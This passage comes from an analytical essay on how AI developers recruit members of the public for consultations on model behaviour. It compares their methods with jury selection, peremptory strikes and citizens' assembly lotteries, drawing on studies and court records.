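A person has to join the platform, see the study while it is open and choose it over other activities. Differences at these steps multiply in the same way as the retention rates described earlier. If a study fills up in one day, a member who logs in every day will have an opportunity to take it, while someone who logs in on one random day a month has about a 1 in 30 chance of logging in that day. Habitual survey-takers can therefore dominate a sample even when it is balanced by age, gender and race.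 If the study's title mentions AI, the sample may also tilt toward people interested in the subject.

Opt-in samples miss people who have no internet access, have no account that can receive payment, live in a country where the platform does not recruit, or can't read its instructions. People who work long hours may have no time for surveys, and people who distrust technology companies may not want to give one their personal details. An hourly rate of $12 to $15 will also attract students and people between jobs more than well-paid professionals. Income quotas help include those professionals, though the ones who sign up may be unusual.

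Collective Dialogues acknowledges that its method suits publics that are "generally online and technologically literate". The team suggests reaching others through in-person help, voice calls and established messaging apps, which would cost more than the roughly $10,000 it spent on each subject.

### Attention checks, bot checks and AI-written answers

Researchers who pay strangers to answer surveys have to expect that some will click at random, open several accounts or use software to answer. To catch inattentive participants, researchers can include an attention check, typically an instruction to select "strongly disagree". To catch bots, they can set a visual puzzle or flag several responses from one internet connection. They may also search written answers for signs that an AI model produced them. AI-written answers are especially awkward for an AI consultation, because a company that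 asks the public how its model should behave could end up receiving a model's opinions.

Attention checks can remove a noticeable share of a sample. For *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents*, Anthis, Burke and colleagues (2026) recruited Americans through Prolific for an experiment on making AI policy. They excluded 68 of the 814 people who completed it (8.4%) for failing an attention check.

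We can learn little from a figure like this about who was excluded. Suppose 1,000 people complete a survey, and 50 of them are not paying attention. If the check catches 90% of the inattentive people and wrongly fails 4% of the others, it removes 45 inattentive people and 38 attentive ones. The exclusion rate is 8.3%, and nearly half of those excluded were paying attention. A much better check could produce the same rate in a survey with more inattentive people.

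The more attention checks a survey requires people to pass, the more attentive people it wrongly excludes. If each check wrongly fails 3% of attentive people, independently of the others, a survey that requires everyone to pass five will lose 14% of them. The failures are unlikely to be independent, because someone who struggles with the wording of one check will probably struggle with the next. The survey may therefore repeatedly exclude the same kinds of people.

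Response-quality checks likely exclude some people reading in a second language, people with limited literacy or certain cognitive disabilities, and people filling in a long form on a small phone. A visual puzzle meant to block bots can stop a blind person who uses a screen reader, and a limit of one response per connection can shut out a second member of a household or someone using a library computer. A person who writes in their own language and pastes in a machine translation may look as though they had an AI model write the answer. Overall exclusion rates don't show how often each of these things happens in AI consultations. To find out, researchers would need to record people's traits before the check, compare the traits of those who failed and those who passed, and then interview some of those who failed.

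Simple checks are also becoming harder to justify because current AI models can easily follow an instruction to select "strongly disagree". If all 50 inattentive respondents in the example were AI agents that passed, the check would catch none of them and still remove 38 real people. Developers could reduce the losses by giving people a second try, offering checks in several languages and formats, and publishing results with and without the excluded respondents. Recruiting people by post or in person and confirming their identities would make fake accounts harder to create, but it would cost more and reduce privacy.

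### Company forums and what they disclose

Like OpenAI and Anthropic, Google and Meta have commissioned projects based on deliberative democracy. Malkin and Alnemr describe all four companies' projects in a technical paper. Meta has held its forums with Stanford University. Participants discuss a subject with each other, which gives them more chance to learn about it than a survey does but also takes more of their time.

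Meta's *Our 2024 Community Forum on Generative AI* covers an October 2024 event in which 887 people from India, Turkey, Nigeria, Saudi Arabia and South Africa discussed how personal and how proactive AI agents should be. Meta describes the target population inconsistently. It first says the forum sought feedback from "Meta's users", then says the results broadly suggest that "the public in these regions" supports personalized AI. The public also includes people who avoid Meta's products, perhaps because they dislike how the company uses personal data, and they might well feel differently about personalization.

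Because the organizers recruited separately in each country, Stanford CDDRL's *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis* (2025) recommends treating the event as five independent deliberations, which averaged 177 participants each. Another 1,033 people formed a control group that did not deliberate. Comparing the two groups helps show whether discussion changed people's minds, but it can't show whom the recruiters missed if they found both groups in the same way.

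In November 2025, several companies took part in a joint forum on AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks on a user's behalf. *People Shaping AI*, from Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab, lists the companies as Cohere, Meta, Oracle, PayPal, DoorDash and Microsoft. Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents* reports a sample of 503 people from India and the United States. Alongside the forum, the Collective Intelligence Project (CIP) ran a round of its Global Dialogues, a series of surveys on AI. According to CIP's *Frontier AI Agents with collective input*, this round explored how far people are willing to trust agents. The two exercises could complement each other, since people who can't attend a discussion may still be able to answer a survey.

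The table compares recruitment across the consultations. "Not stated" means that OpenAI's announcement omits the detail. For details marked with a dash, readers would need the organizers' fuller reports and appendices.

| Exercise | Participants | Sampling frame | Language and screening | Quotas or balancing | Pay | Completion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, collective alignment, 2025 | About 1,000 in 19 countries | Not stated | Had to read English; other criteria not stated | A "wide spread" of traits; quotas not stated | Not stated | Not stated |
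| Collective Dialogues, 2023 | Over 1,500 per subject, US | Prolific | — | Balanced to match the census | $12–15 an hour | About 90% |
| Meta, community forum, 2024 | 887 in five countries | Meta's users, by its own description | — | Called a "representative sample" | — | — |
| Meta and partners, industry-wide forum, 2025 | 503 in India and the US | — | — | Called a "representative sample" | — | — |
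| Anthis and colleagues, 2026 | 814 finished and 746 kept, US | Prolific | Attention check | Age, gender, race or ethnicity, political affiliation | — | — |

In *RelAItionship Building*, Kim, Balloli and colleagues (2025) reviewed 37 projects that involved outside people in developing AI, and found that many left out important details of how they had recruited them. Researchers or developers usually did the recruiting themselves, often through organizations, social media or events. Most of the projects concerned particular systems, such as healthcare tools, rather than general rules for a chatbot. Some of the projects named the groups they had decided not to recruit and, in some cases, explained why, a practice the larger consultations could copy.

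### AI agents that speak for participants

Even a good recruiter will miss people who are willing to give an opinion but have no time for a long discussion. Anthis and colleagues, of the University of Chicago and Google DeepMind, propose giving each person an AI agent. The agent would interview them and argue for their views in a discussion with other agents, and another AI system would draft the policy. A person could then contribute to many more discussions than they could attend. Agents could also discuss technical matters that would take people a long time to learn, or confidential information a company would not show to the public.

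To find out how much say each participant would have, Anthis and colleagues ran 5,947 discussions in which agents represented simulated people. The agents had to divide a budget among four AI safety priorities. The researchers measured a person's influence by how close the group's final budget came to the one that person wanted. If $p_i$ is the percentage the person would give to priority $i$ and $q_i$ is the percentage the group gave it, the similarity is

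$$100 - \frac{1}{2} \sum_{i=1}^{4} |p_i - q_i|$$

A score of 100 means a person got exactly the split they wanted. Someone who wanted a split of 40, 30, 20 and 10 but got 25 for each priority would score 80.

Simulated people had more influence when they told their agents to write longer messages, be less cooperative or state their preferences in numbers. Agents that spoke later also had more influence. Agents based on Claude Opus 5 had more influence than those based on any of the other four models, and agents based on Mistral Large had less. Two people with the same opinions and the same formal right to take part could therefore have unequal power because one writes better prompts or has a better model. A developer could reduce these gaps by assigning everyone the same model, randomizing the speaking order and limiting the length of messages.

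Other exclusions would be harder to spot. The researchers dropped 53 of 6,000 planned discussions because models refused to discuss biological research. A person whose agent refuses to discuss their main concern has no say on it. In an earlier test, agents wrote a policy in prose instead of dividing a budget, and they agreed at the first opportunity every time. The simulated people were easily satisfied with the wording, but real people with strong objections might not have been. A process that reaches agreement this easily could leave out a minority view without anyone having voted against it.

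Anthis and colleagues then tested three processes on the 746 real participants who had passed the attention check. In one, the participant joined a discussion with four AI agents. In another, an agent represented them. In the third, a single AI system interviewed them and wrote a policy. When participants compared the processes on a ten-point scale, they gave direct discussion an average of 7.6, representation by an agent 6.9 and the single system 6.1. Representation therefore closed only a little over half of the gap between the single system and direct discussion, but it closed 68% on a satisfaction questionnaire and 82% on one about fairness. The experiment included no discussion among several humans, so it can't show how agents would compare with an actual citizens' assembly. When participants were asked to imagine that comparison, they were evenly split.

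Some participants felt well represented, but others complained that their agent had given in too easily, and one said it had been "steamrolled". People who already used AI or felt positively about it were more satisfied with all three processes, so a consultation run through agents might appeal most to the kind of people who are already overrepresented online. Participating directly changed people's own budgets by an average of 15.4 percentage points, compared with 13.9 for having an agent. If a panel is partly meant to let people reconsider their views, those who send an agent lose some of that opportunity.

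Agents could raise retention in the later stages of selection, since a person who would have quit a six-hour discussion may finish a short interview. They don't help anyone the recruiter cannot contact. Anthis and colleagues recommend further tests with non-Western populations and with people who don't use survey platforms, and they favor using agents to amplify human input rather than replace it.

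### The public's role in the current documents

Staff and experts have contributed more than recruited panels to the documents that now guide the models. Anthropic sought feedback from external experts and earlier Claude models while writing the constitution it published in January 2026. It expects to consult more experts on future versions, including specialists in law, philosophy, theology and psychology. Its announcement mentions no recruited members of the public. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) lists "several Claude models" among its authors and thanks Anthropic colleagues and external reviewers. Willison (2026) noticed that two of the 15 external reviewers it names are Catholic clergy.

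Expert reviewers can catch errors that a random member of the public would miss, and Anthropic does not present them as representative of any group. But Anthropic chose them, and people outside its network had no equivalent way to take part. Anyone can read and criticize the published constitution, and Anthropic says it hopes an outside community will form to do so. Such a community would again favor people who follow AI closely enough to know the document exists.

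OpenAI gives the public a somewhat larger role. In March 2026 it said that anyone at the company can propose a change to the Model Spec, that dozens of employees have contributed text, and that staff from a range of departments approve the final version. It says that many changes since the first release came from public feedback, which it gathered through forms, published criticism and deliberate efforts to collect democratic input. The 2025 study is one such effort. A feedback form has no quotas or target population, so it mostly collects the views of users motivated enough to complain or make suggestions.

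The recruited participants' influence is harder to judge in the October 2026 version, which reorganized the Spec around five values and retired most of its detailed guidance on style. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) lists research, real-world use and feedback as the sources of future improvements and does not mention a new panel. Some of the changes that OpenAI adopted after the 2025 study may have survived the reorganization. OpenAI could let outsiders check by publishing a list that traces each of those changes to the current text and shows whether it was kept, reworded or dropped.

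## What court records show about who is removed from juries

US courts document jury selection in more detail than AI developers have reported their own recruitment. Lawyers question prospective jurors, a court reporter takes down the answers, and the transcript shows which side removed whom. Researchers have used these transcripts to count removals by race and to test whether factors other than race explain the differences. Much less is known about people who never reach the courtroom.

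### From the source list to the courtroom

Courts summon jurors from a source list, which is their sampling frame. Arizona builds its list from voter registrations and driver's licenses, so an adult with neither cannot receive a summons. *Arizona's Elimination of Peremptory Challenges* (McMurdie, Carroll and colleagues) suggests that some racial and ethnic minorities may be missing from these lists more often than other people. Nobody has good figures on this. When a state task force tried to evaluate the lists in 2021, it found that courts did not consistently have detailed data on summonses and response rates.

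DeCamp and DeCamp (2020) note in *It's Still about Race* that many Black Americans drop out of the jury pool after the court mails its summonses but before lawyers can question them, because they have a criminal conviction, live where a summons can't reach them, or can't afford to lose the wages.

Courts also disqualify people who don't meet requirements on citizenship, language or criminal record. Rules on felony convictions vary widely. As Goldenberg explains in *From Venire to Voir Dire*, Arizona barred people from jury service until the end of their sentence after a first felony conviction and for life after a second, unless they regained their civil rights. Maine had no such restriction.

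Other people ask the court to excuse them because they can't afford to serve. Until 2022, most Arizona jurors received $12 a day plus mileage, about what the Collective Dialogues team paid its participants for an hour. Employers could not fire people for serving, but hourly workers could lose their wages. McMurdie and colleagues point out that Black workers in Arizona earn 72 cents, and Hispanic workers 68 cents, for every dollar that white workers earn. Excusing people for hardship spares them lost income, but it probably also makes the jury pool whiter and richer.

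Figures from Maricopa County, where over 60% of Arizonans live, show how hard these early losses are to measure. In 2019, 76.6% of people in the county's criminal jury pools identified as white. In the 2020 census, 59.8% of residents identified as only white, and 72.7% as white with or without another race. White people were therefore overrepresented in the pools by about 17 or about 4 percentage points, depending on the census figure used. Neither comparison is exact, because the court's form allowed only one answer on race and the census counts children and non-citizens, who can't serve. Between the pool and the jury, the white share rose by another 3.4 points, to 80%. The losses before the courthouse could therefore have been about as large as those inside it, or several times larger.

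Prospective jurors answer questions about their background and opinions, and the judge can remove them for cause. Judges have often kept jurors whose impartiality was in doubt after asking whether they could set their opinions aside. Jurors tend to say yes, because few people want to tell a judge that they can't follow the law. Removal for cause can affect groups unequally. In death penalty cases in Wake County, North Carolina, judges removed 27% of Black prospective jurors and 12% of white ones for being unwilling to impose a death sentence, according to the Death Penalty Information Center.

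Lawyers then use their peremptory strikes on the people who are left. In 614 Maricopa County trials from 2018 and 2019, courts needed an average of 4.3 prospective jurors for each one they seated, so more than three-quarters did not serve.

### The test for an unrepresentative pool

The Sixth Amendment entitles criminal defendants to a jury drawn from a fair cross-section of the community. In *Duren v. Missouri* (1979), the Supreme Court set out three things a defendant must show to challenge a jury pool:

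1. The missing group is distinctive in the community.
2. Its share of jury pools is not fair and reasonable in relation to its share of the population.
3. The shortfall comes from systematic exclusion, meaning that the selection process itself causes it.

The defendant does not have to prove that anyone meant to exclude the group. If all three conditions hold, the state must show that the practice serves a significant interest.

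Billy Duren challenged a rule in Jackson County, Missouri, that let any woman decline jury service. Officials treated women who failed to appear as having declined. Women made up 54% of the county's adults, 26.7% of the people summoned and 14.5% of those in the weekly jury pools. These shares imply that a woman was about 31% as likely as a man to be summoned and, once summoned, about 47% as likely to end up in a pool. Overall, a woman was about 14% as likely as a man to reach a pool. The Court ruled in Duren's favor.

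Courts measure a shortfall in two main ways. If a group makes up a share $p$ of the population and $q$ of the pool, then

$$\text{absolute disparity} = p - q \qquad \text{comparative disparity} = \frac{p - q}{p}$$

In Duren's case, the absolute disparity was 39.5 percentage points and the comparative disparity was 73%. The choice of measure matters most for small groups. If a group makes up 5% of the population and none of its members reach the pool, the comparative disparity is 100%, but the absolute disparity is only 5 points.

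The third condition is often the hardest to meet. In *Berghuis v. Smith* (2010), a Black defendant in Michigan showed that Black people made up 7.28% of his county's eligible jurors but 6% of the jury pool. He blamed several practices, including excusing people for hardship, relying on mailed notices and not following up with people who did not reply. The Supreme Court held that its precedents did not clearly let a defendant prove systematic exclusion just by listing factors that might have contributed. It also declined to choose between the measures of disparity. Many of the losses described above are therefore difficult to challenge in court, even when they accumulate.

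The test covers only the pool. A defendant has no right to a jury whose 12 members match the population.

AI developers have no such legal duty, but a test based on effects and causes is still useful for examining a screening question. Anthropic's 2023 screen was systematic because the team applied the same rule to everyone, but nobody can measure the shortfall without a count of the people screened out.

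### Why objections to strikes rarely succeed

In *Batson v. Kentucky* (1986), the Supreme Court prohibited prosecutors from using peremptory strikes to remove prospective jurors because of their race. It later extended the ban to defense lawyers and to strikes based on sex.

A judge handles an objection to a strike in three steps, which the Supreme Court restated in *Pitchford v. Cain* (2026). The objecting lawyer makes an initial showing that the strike was based on race. The lawyer who made the strike must then offer a race-neutral reason. Finally, the objecting lawyer can argue that this reason is a pretext, and the judge decides whether it is, based on all the relevant evidence.

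Terry Pitchford, a Black teenager, was tried in a Mississippi county that was about 40% Black. Challenges for cause greatly reduced the number of Black candidates, the local news site Our Tupelo reported. The prosecutor then struck four of the five who remained. The prosecutor's reasons were that one had come back to court 15 minutes late, two had brothers convicted of violent offenses, and the fourth was, like Pitchford, a young, unmarried father. The judge declared each reason race neutral and moved on without letting the defense argue that the prosecutor had kept white jurors in similar circumstances. A jury of 11 white people and one Black person sentenced Pitchford to death.

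After more than 20 years, the Supreme Court ruled five to four that Mississippi's highest court had been unreasonable in finding that Pitchford had given up his objection. The ruling was based on the missing third step, so a judge who hears the defense's argument could still accept the same four reasons. Justice Gorsuch wrote in dissent that the decision's impact was at least limited, the Washington Examiner reported in *Supreme Court sides with death row inmate*.

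Objections to a juror's removal rarely succeed because the reason given for it only has to be race-neutral on its face. A brother's conviction qualifies, even though a rule against people with convicted relatives would remove Black jurors at a higher rate. Bellin and Semitsu reviewed 269 federal decisions on such objections and found that courts had accepted many reasons likely to disproportionately exclude particular racial or ethnic groups (described in Grosso and O'Brien 2012).

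To uphold an objection to a juror's removal, a judge must find that the lawyer acted because of race and then gave a false explanation. Grosso told NPR that the people in a courtroom all know each other and hesitate to call a colleague's decision racist (Corley, 2021).

Lawyers who give a race-neutral reason for striking a Black juror may believe it. In an experiment by Sommers and Norton, college students, law students and trial lawyers played a prosecutor with one strike left and two candidates. One candidate was a journalist who had written about police misconduct, and the other doubted the kind of statistics the prosecution planned to use. The researchers varied which of the two was Black. Participants struck the Black candidate more often but almost never mentioned race. Instead, they cited the journalist's work or the other candidate's doubts about statistics, depending on whom they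 had struck. The effect was statistically significant among both groups of students and marginal among the lawyers, who numbered only 28.

Defendants almost always lose *Batson* claims on appeal. In Arizona, appeal courts found a violation in 4.4% of the cases they decided on the merits and sent another 2.5% back for further findings. According to the Death Penalty Information Center, a 2016 review of 114 such cases in North Carolina showed that state courts there had never found a violation when the prosecutor had given a reason for striking a juror of color. These figures understate *Batson*'s effect because they leave out objections that trial judges upheld and strikes that lawyers decided not to attempt.

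A ban on deliberate exclusion would probably do equally little for AI panels. Huang and colleagues had an honest, neutral reason for their screen, and that reason would have satisfied *Batson* regardless of how the screen changed the sample.

### What the strike studies found

Grosso and O'Brien examined 173 capital trials in North Carolina, covering nearly everyone who was on the state's death row in July 2010. Staff attorneys used court files, transcripts and public records to identify the race of all but seven of the 7,400 jury candidates prosecutors could have struck. Prosecutors struck 636 of the 1,208 Black candidates (52.6%) and 1,592 of the 6,185 others (25.7%).

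The racial gap in prosecutors' strikes remained when Grosso and O'Brien excluded candidates with reservations about the death penalty. Those reservations could have explained the gap, because Black Americans are less likely to support the death penalty and a prosecutor in a capital trial may strike people who have doubts about it. Judges had already removed people for outright opposition, and the researchers did not count them. For about a quarter of the candidates, the researchers recorded about 65 other characteristics. From this group, they excluded everyone who had reservations about the death penalty, was unemployed, knew someone involved in the trial, or had been accused of a crime or was close to someone who had. Prosecutors had struck 39.7% of the remaining Black candidates and 19.0% of the others.

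Grosso and O'Brien also used logistic regression to adjust for many characteristics at once. This method compares odds, which are $p/(1-p)$ if prosecutors strike a fraction $p$ of a group. A Black candidate's odds of being struck were about 3.2 times those of other candidates before adjustment and 2.48 times after. The other characteristics may explain some of the gap, but most of it remained. O'Brien and Grosso (2023), in *Report on North Carolina Jury Selection Study*, added three more trials and found almost the same strike rates, with an adjusted odds ratio of 2.61.

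The sample includes only trials that ended in a death sentence. If juries with fewer Black members are more likely to impose one, the study would overrepresent trials in which prosecutors had struck many Black candidates. However, O'Brien and Grosso cite a study of more than 1,300 ordinary felony trials in North Carolina in 2011, in which prosecutors also removed Black candidates at about twice the rate of white ones. The pattern is therefore unlikely to come mainly from the choice of death penalty cases.

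The gap was even wider in one Mississippi court district. APM Reports, a team of investigative journalists, collected data on 225 trials from 1992 to 2017 and found that prosecutors had struck 50% of eligible Black candidates and 11% of eligible white ones. DeCamp and DeCamp analyzed the 89 trials, held between 1992 and 2012, for which the journalists had detailed information on the candidates. They used propensity score matching to compare people of different races who were similar in their other recorded characteristics and answers. After matching 2,542 candidates, they estimated that prosecutors were 4.51 times as likely to strike a Black person as a comparable white person.

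The Mississippi figure describes a single prosecutor's office and may not apply elsewhere. Doug Evans was the district attorney throughout the period, and he also struck the four Black candidates in Pitchford's case. Evans tried another Black defendant, Curtis Flowers, six times for the same crime. In those trials he struck 41 of the 42 Black candidates he could have, according to the Equal Justice Initiative's *Supreme Court Rules for Man on Mississippi Death Row*. North Carolina's figures come from more than half of the state's counties, so they are a better guide to ordinary practice.

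Neither study can rule out factors that a transcript doesn't record, such as a candidate's tone of voice. But to explain the results, these factors would have to vary strongly with race and matter to prosecutors.

### Why defense strikes do not restore the balance

Defense lawyers tend to strike white people from juries. The table shows their strikes alongside the prosecution's. Grosso and O'Brien describe the Philadelphia study by Baldus and colleagues and Rose's study of 13 felony trials.

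| Trials | Prosecution strikes | Defense strikes |
|---|---|---|
| North Carolina, 173 capital trials | 52.6% of Black candidates, 25.7% of others | Not analyzed |
| Mississippi, 89 trials in one district | Black candidates 4.51 times as likely as white ones to be struck | White candidates 4.21 times as likely as Black ones to be struck |
| Philadelphia, 317 capital trials | 51% of Black candidates, 26% of others | 26% of Black candidates, 54% of others |
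| North Carolina, 13 felony trials | 60% of strikes used on Black candidates, who were 32% of the pool | 87% of strikes used on white candidates, who were 68% of the pool |

Some lawyers defend peremptory strikes by arguing that the two sides' strikes cancel out. In Philadelphia, one side's strike rates for Black and other candidates were nearly the reverse of the other side's. If every candidate had faced both sides at these rates, about 36% of Black candidates and 34% of others would have remained.

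But equal and opposite preferences don't have equal effects when one group is small, because a prosecutor can run out of Black candidates to strike, while a defense lawyer is unlikely to run out of white ones. Suppose a pool of 30 people contains 6 Black and 24 white candidates, and each side has nine strikes. The prosecution strikes five Black and four white candidates, and the defense strikes nine white ones. That leaves a jury of 11 white people and one Black person. The Black share has fallen from 20% to about 8%, even though the defense used all its strikes on white candidates.

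DeCamp and DeCamp argued in 2020 that peremptory strikes made juries less diverse. Their later study of 208 Mississippi trials, *Racially Imbalanced Peremptory Challenges by the Defense as a Reactionary Process*, found that defense lawyers responded to the prosecution's strikes. The average proportion of Black jurors did not change significantly, but the proportion varied more from jury to jury. If one jury has no Black members and the next has six, the average is three, the same as if both had three. That average doesn't help the defendant whose jury has none. A developer that convenes a single panel is in much the same position, because it can't rely on a later panel to correct the first.

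Even if the prosecution's and defense's strikes cancelled out exactly, the individual strikes would not be fair. The Supreme Court has held that people have a right not to be excluded from jury service because of their race, and a Black woman struck by the prosecution is not helped when the defense strikes a white man.

### What happened when Arizona abolished peremptory strikes

In January 2022 Arizona became the first state to abolish peremptory strikes. Its Supreme Court adopted a petition from two appeal judges, Peter Swann and Paul McMurdie, over a rival proposal from a group of lawyers and judges to tighten the *Batson* test. A lawyer who wants to remove a juror must now show that the person probably can't be impartial, unless both sides agree to the removal. To help lawyers do this, the new rules give them more time for questions, encourage written questionnaires and discourage judges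 from coaxing doubtful jurors into saying they can be fair.

McMurdie and colleagues compared Maricopa County in 2019, the last full year before the pandemic, with 2022. McMurdie had proposed the reform they were evaluating, but most of the figures came from the Arizona Judicial Council, which oversees the state's courts.

| Maricopa County | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Non-white loss between pool and jury, criminal cases | 3.4 percentage points | About a third smaller |
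| Non-white loss, civil cases | 2.5 percentage points | About a sixth smaller |
| Hispanic loss | — | Much smaller in criminal cases, larger in civil cases |
| Hung criminal juries | 27 of 409 (6.6%) | 13 of 195 (6.7%) |
| Criminal mistrials | 23 of 451 (5.1%) | 3 of 195 (1.5%) |
| Charges ending in conviction | 81.9% | 79.0% |
| Average time to select a jury | 0.72 days | 0.78 days |
| Prospective jurors needed per seated juror | 4.3 | 3.1 |

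The first two "before" figures are differences between the white share of jury pools and the white share of juries in 2019. The last two combine 2018 and 2019, and the data for the 2022 conviction rate extend into April 2023.

The improvement in criminal cases is small. Cutting the loss of 3.4 points by a third is a gain of a little over one point, or about one extra non-white juror for every seven juries of 12. This fits the Council's finding that the number of people of color on criminal juries rose by 6%, if that is a relative change from about 20% of jurors. Even with ten people on each jury, the margin of error on a comparison between the two years would be about two points, so the rise could be due to chance. The results for Hispanic jurors are another reason for caution, because they went in opposite directions in criminal and civil cases.

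Several other things changed around the time peremptory strikes ended. Lawyers could question jurors for longer, and by April 2022, 85% of Maricopa County's judges were using questionnaires written for the particular case. From September 2022, jurors whose employers did not pay them in full could claim between $40 and $300 a day, even for short trials. The pandemic may have changed who was willing to come to court. The number of criminal juries also fell by about half, and the cases that went to trial in 2022 may have been different. With only one year on each side and no comparison county, we cannot separate these effects from the effect of ending strikes. A better study would follow several years of trials and compare the county with a similar one in a state that kept peremptory strikes.

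### The case for keeping strikes

Opponents of abolition argued that some biased people will insist they are fair, leaving a judge no grounds to remove them. Lawyers who have prepared the case may notice a bias that the judge misses, and judges are biased too. Some opponents worried especially about defendants, whom strikes protect from jurors who lean toward conviction. Others expected jury selection to take longer and lead to more appeals.

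The Maricopa figures are fairly good evidence against the concern about time, since selecting a jury took only slightly longer and the courts needed fewer people. They are weaker evidence about bias, because a jury hangs only when its members can't agree, and jurors who share a bias can reach a verdict quickly. The hung-jury comparison is also imprecise. With 195 juries in 2022, the difference between the two years has a margin of error of about 4 percentage points, so the data are consistent with a rise from 7% to about 11%. The conviction rate fell slightly, which doesn't support the fear that defendants would do worse on average, but it can't show whether juries convicted the right people.

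*Facile Racial Justice* complicates the racial-justice case for abolishing peremptory strikes and points to racial disparities in removals for cause. Arizona still allows removals for cause, and judges now decide all the contested ones. If judges more readily doubt the impartiality of people who distrust the police, abolition could move some of the exclusion from lawyers to judges without ending it.

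Arizona judges and lawyers disagree about the state's elimination of peremptory challenges. Fradella, Spohn and colleagues (2025), in *Justice system actors' perceptions of the elimination of peremptory challenges in Arizona*, surveyed 195 of them and found significant differences between the two groups in their support for the ban and in whether they thought it harmed the selection of fair jurors. Judges who supported the ban mainly valued efficiency. Trial lawyers objected to losing control over selection and thought that trials had become less fair. Both groups have an interest in the answer, because the ban makes judges' work easier and takes a tool away from lawyers. *Evaluating the Elimination of Peremptory Challenges in Arizona*, which draws on interviews with public defenders, is more favorable. It concludes that the reform is workable because the new rules on questioning jurors preserve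 some of the functions of peremptory challenges.

Better evidence may come from Arizona State University. In 2022 the National Institute of Justice, a federal research agency, gave the university and its partners $2.7 million to study the ban's effects on jury selection and racial diversity. The team had not released its report when McMurdie and colleagues published their article. The university's smaller *RAPID* project, funded with about $200,000 from the National Science Foundation, ended in November 2024, but the university's listing gives no results.

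### Other ways to limit strikes

Frampton and Osowski (2024), in *The End of Batson*, trace how states built on one another's reforms in response to the US Supreme Court's weak efforts against racial exclusion. Under Washington's 2018 rule, the first of these reforms, a judge must refuse a strike if an objective observer "could view race or ethnicity as a factor" in it, whatever the lawyer intended. The rule also presumes some common reasons invalid, including a juror's distrust of the police or past contact with them. A lawyer who objects to a juror's demeanor must notify the court, and someone else must have seen the behavior.

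Critics said that race could conceivably be a factor in almost any strike, so judges might refuse every strike. Others expected lawyers to learn which reasons were still safe to give. Washington's appeal courts reversed only one ruling on a strike between 1995 and 2017, but at least eight in the first few years under the new rule. These reversals show that objections became easier to win, but they can't show whether juries became more representative. California adopted a similar rule with a slightly stricter standard, requiring a "substantial likelihood" that a reasonable person would see race or another protected trait as a factor.

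England and Wales abolished peremptory strikes in 1988, and Canada did so in 2019, citing concern about discrimination and public confidence. When Arizona abolished them, it gave lawyers more time to question jurors. English lawyers generally don't question jurors about their opinions, so English courts rely much more on random selection and remove fewer people for their views.

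## What recruitment records show about citizens' assemblies

Citizens' assemblies also start with random selection, but people can ignore the invitation, and most do. Organizers therefore usually run a civic lottery in two stages. They first send invitations to thousands of randomly chosen people or addresses. Then they draw the members at random from the volunteers, using quotas or weights to make the group more representative of the population.

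### How many people accept, and why others don't

For a 2025 assembly on AI in French-speaking Switzerland, organizers invited 7,000 people, and 177 of them (2.5%) were willing and available. *A New Way to Hear from the Public*, an article written in partnership with the company Civic Marketplace, mentions acceptance rates as high as 15% for some assemblies outside the United States.

Even a low response rate can give organizers several volunteers for each seat. The Swiss organizers had more than four. Three US assemblies analyzed in *Alternates, Assemble! Selecting Optimal Alternates for Citizens' Assemblies* (Assos, Baharav and colleagues, 2025) had roughly seven, six and three volunteers who were not selected for every member.

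Organizers tend to attribute refusals to a lack of time or confidence. The Swiss organizers blamed short deadlines and a technical subject. Mackey Guenther, who helped run a 2026 assembly on AI in Snohomish County, Washington, says in KNKX's *Snohomish County looks to its residents for AI policy* (2026) that traditional public meetings often attract older, retired homeowners and miss younger working families. Other people may not believe the invitation is real. In *Citizens' assembly on public services with AI*, Eva Dalyan, a carer in Germany, recalls thinking hers was a joke because she had not gone to university and had nothing to do with politics. She accepted anyway, but if someone with the same reaction threw the letter away, their absence would have little to do with free time.

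This evidence is thin because it comes from organizers and from one person who accepted an invitation. Organizers who invite people by post still have the addresses of those who never replied. They could visit a random sample of these people and ask whether they saw the letter, whether they believed it and what stopped them from replying.

### From 7,000 letters to 40 members

The Swiss assembly is unusually well documented. EPFL AI Center's *Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence* (2026) describes the people who answered the invitation, those who volunteered and those who took part. EPFL, a technical university in Lausanne, organized the assembly with the University of Geneva. Switzerland's Federal Statistical Office supplied the addresses of 7,000 randomly selected people aged 16 and over, balanced by age and sex. The invitation letter asked each person to fill in an online questionnaire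 about AI and say whether they could attend for four full days over two weekends. In total, 734 people answered the questionnaire, including the 177 who volunteered.

The organizers then chose 40 members with a weighted lottery. They set targets for traits such as age, sex, education and political position, based on population statistics and the responses they had. They weighted each volunteer's chance of selection to bring the group as close as possible to all the targets at once. If someone refused or could not come, the organizers drew a replacement in the same way. Unlike strict quotas, this method can miss a target by a few people.

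| | Answered the questionnaire | Willing and available | Members |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of people | 734 | 177 | 40 |
| University education | 44.0% | 49.2% | 37.5% |
| Right-wing (8–10 on a scale from 0 to 10) | 11.2% | 6.8% | 8.1% |
| Left-wing (0–3) | 25.8% | 27.3% | 29.7% |
| Living in the canton of Vaud | 17.3% | 26.6% | 22.5% |

The political percentages leave out people who did not answer that question: 71 respondents, 16 volunteers and three members.

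The education figures correspond to 323 graduates among the respondents, 87 among the volunteers and 15 among the members. About 27% of the graduates volunteered, compared with 22% of everyone else, a difference that could be due to chance. The draw more than offset this difference, because only 17% of the graduates who volunteered became members, compared with 28% of the other volunteers. Graduates therefore had a smaller share of the seats than of the questionnaire responses. That may have been the right result, because graduates may have been more likely to answer the questionnaire. But the organizers do not give the share of graduates in the population, so readers can't check whether 37.5% of the seats was on target.

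The draw narrowed the political gap but did not close it. Three of the 74 respondents who placed themselves on the right became members. Eleven of the 74 (about 15%) had volunteered, compared with 25% of others who answered the question. This difference is less likely to be chance than the one in education, although it is based on only 11 volunteers. Replacing one other member with a fourth from the right would have raised the right's share to 10.8%, almost the same as among respondents. Depending on their views, the three members who did not state a position could also have closed the gap or widened it slightly.

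A difference of one person can still matter in a small assembly. On the third day the members split into five working groups, each with its own issue. Only three members had placed themselves on the right, so at least two groups had no one from the right.

The largest difference in the table is geographic. About 37% of respondents from Vaud, the canton where EPFL is located, volunteered, compared with 21% of those from elsewhere. Travel time is one likely reason. The draw reduced Vaud's share, but it also gave Jura, a much smaller canton, eight members to Vaud's nine. The organizers warn that in a group of 40, a few refusals and replacements can noticeably change the balance between cantons.

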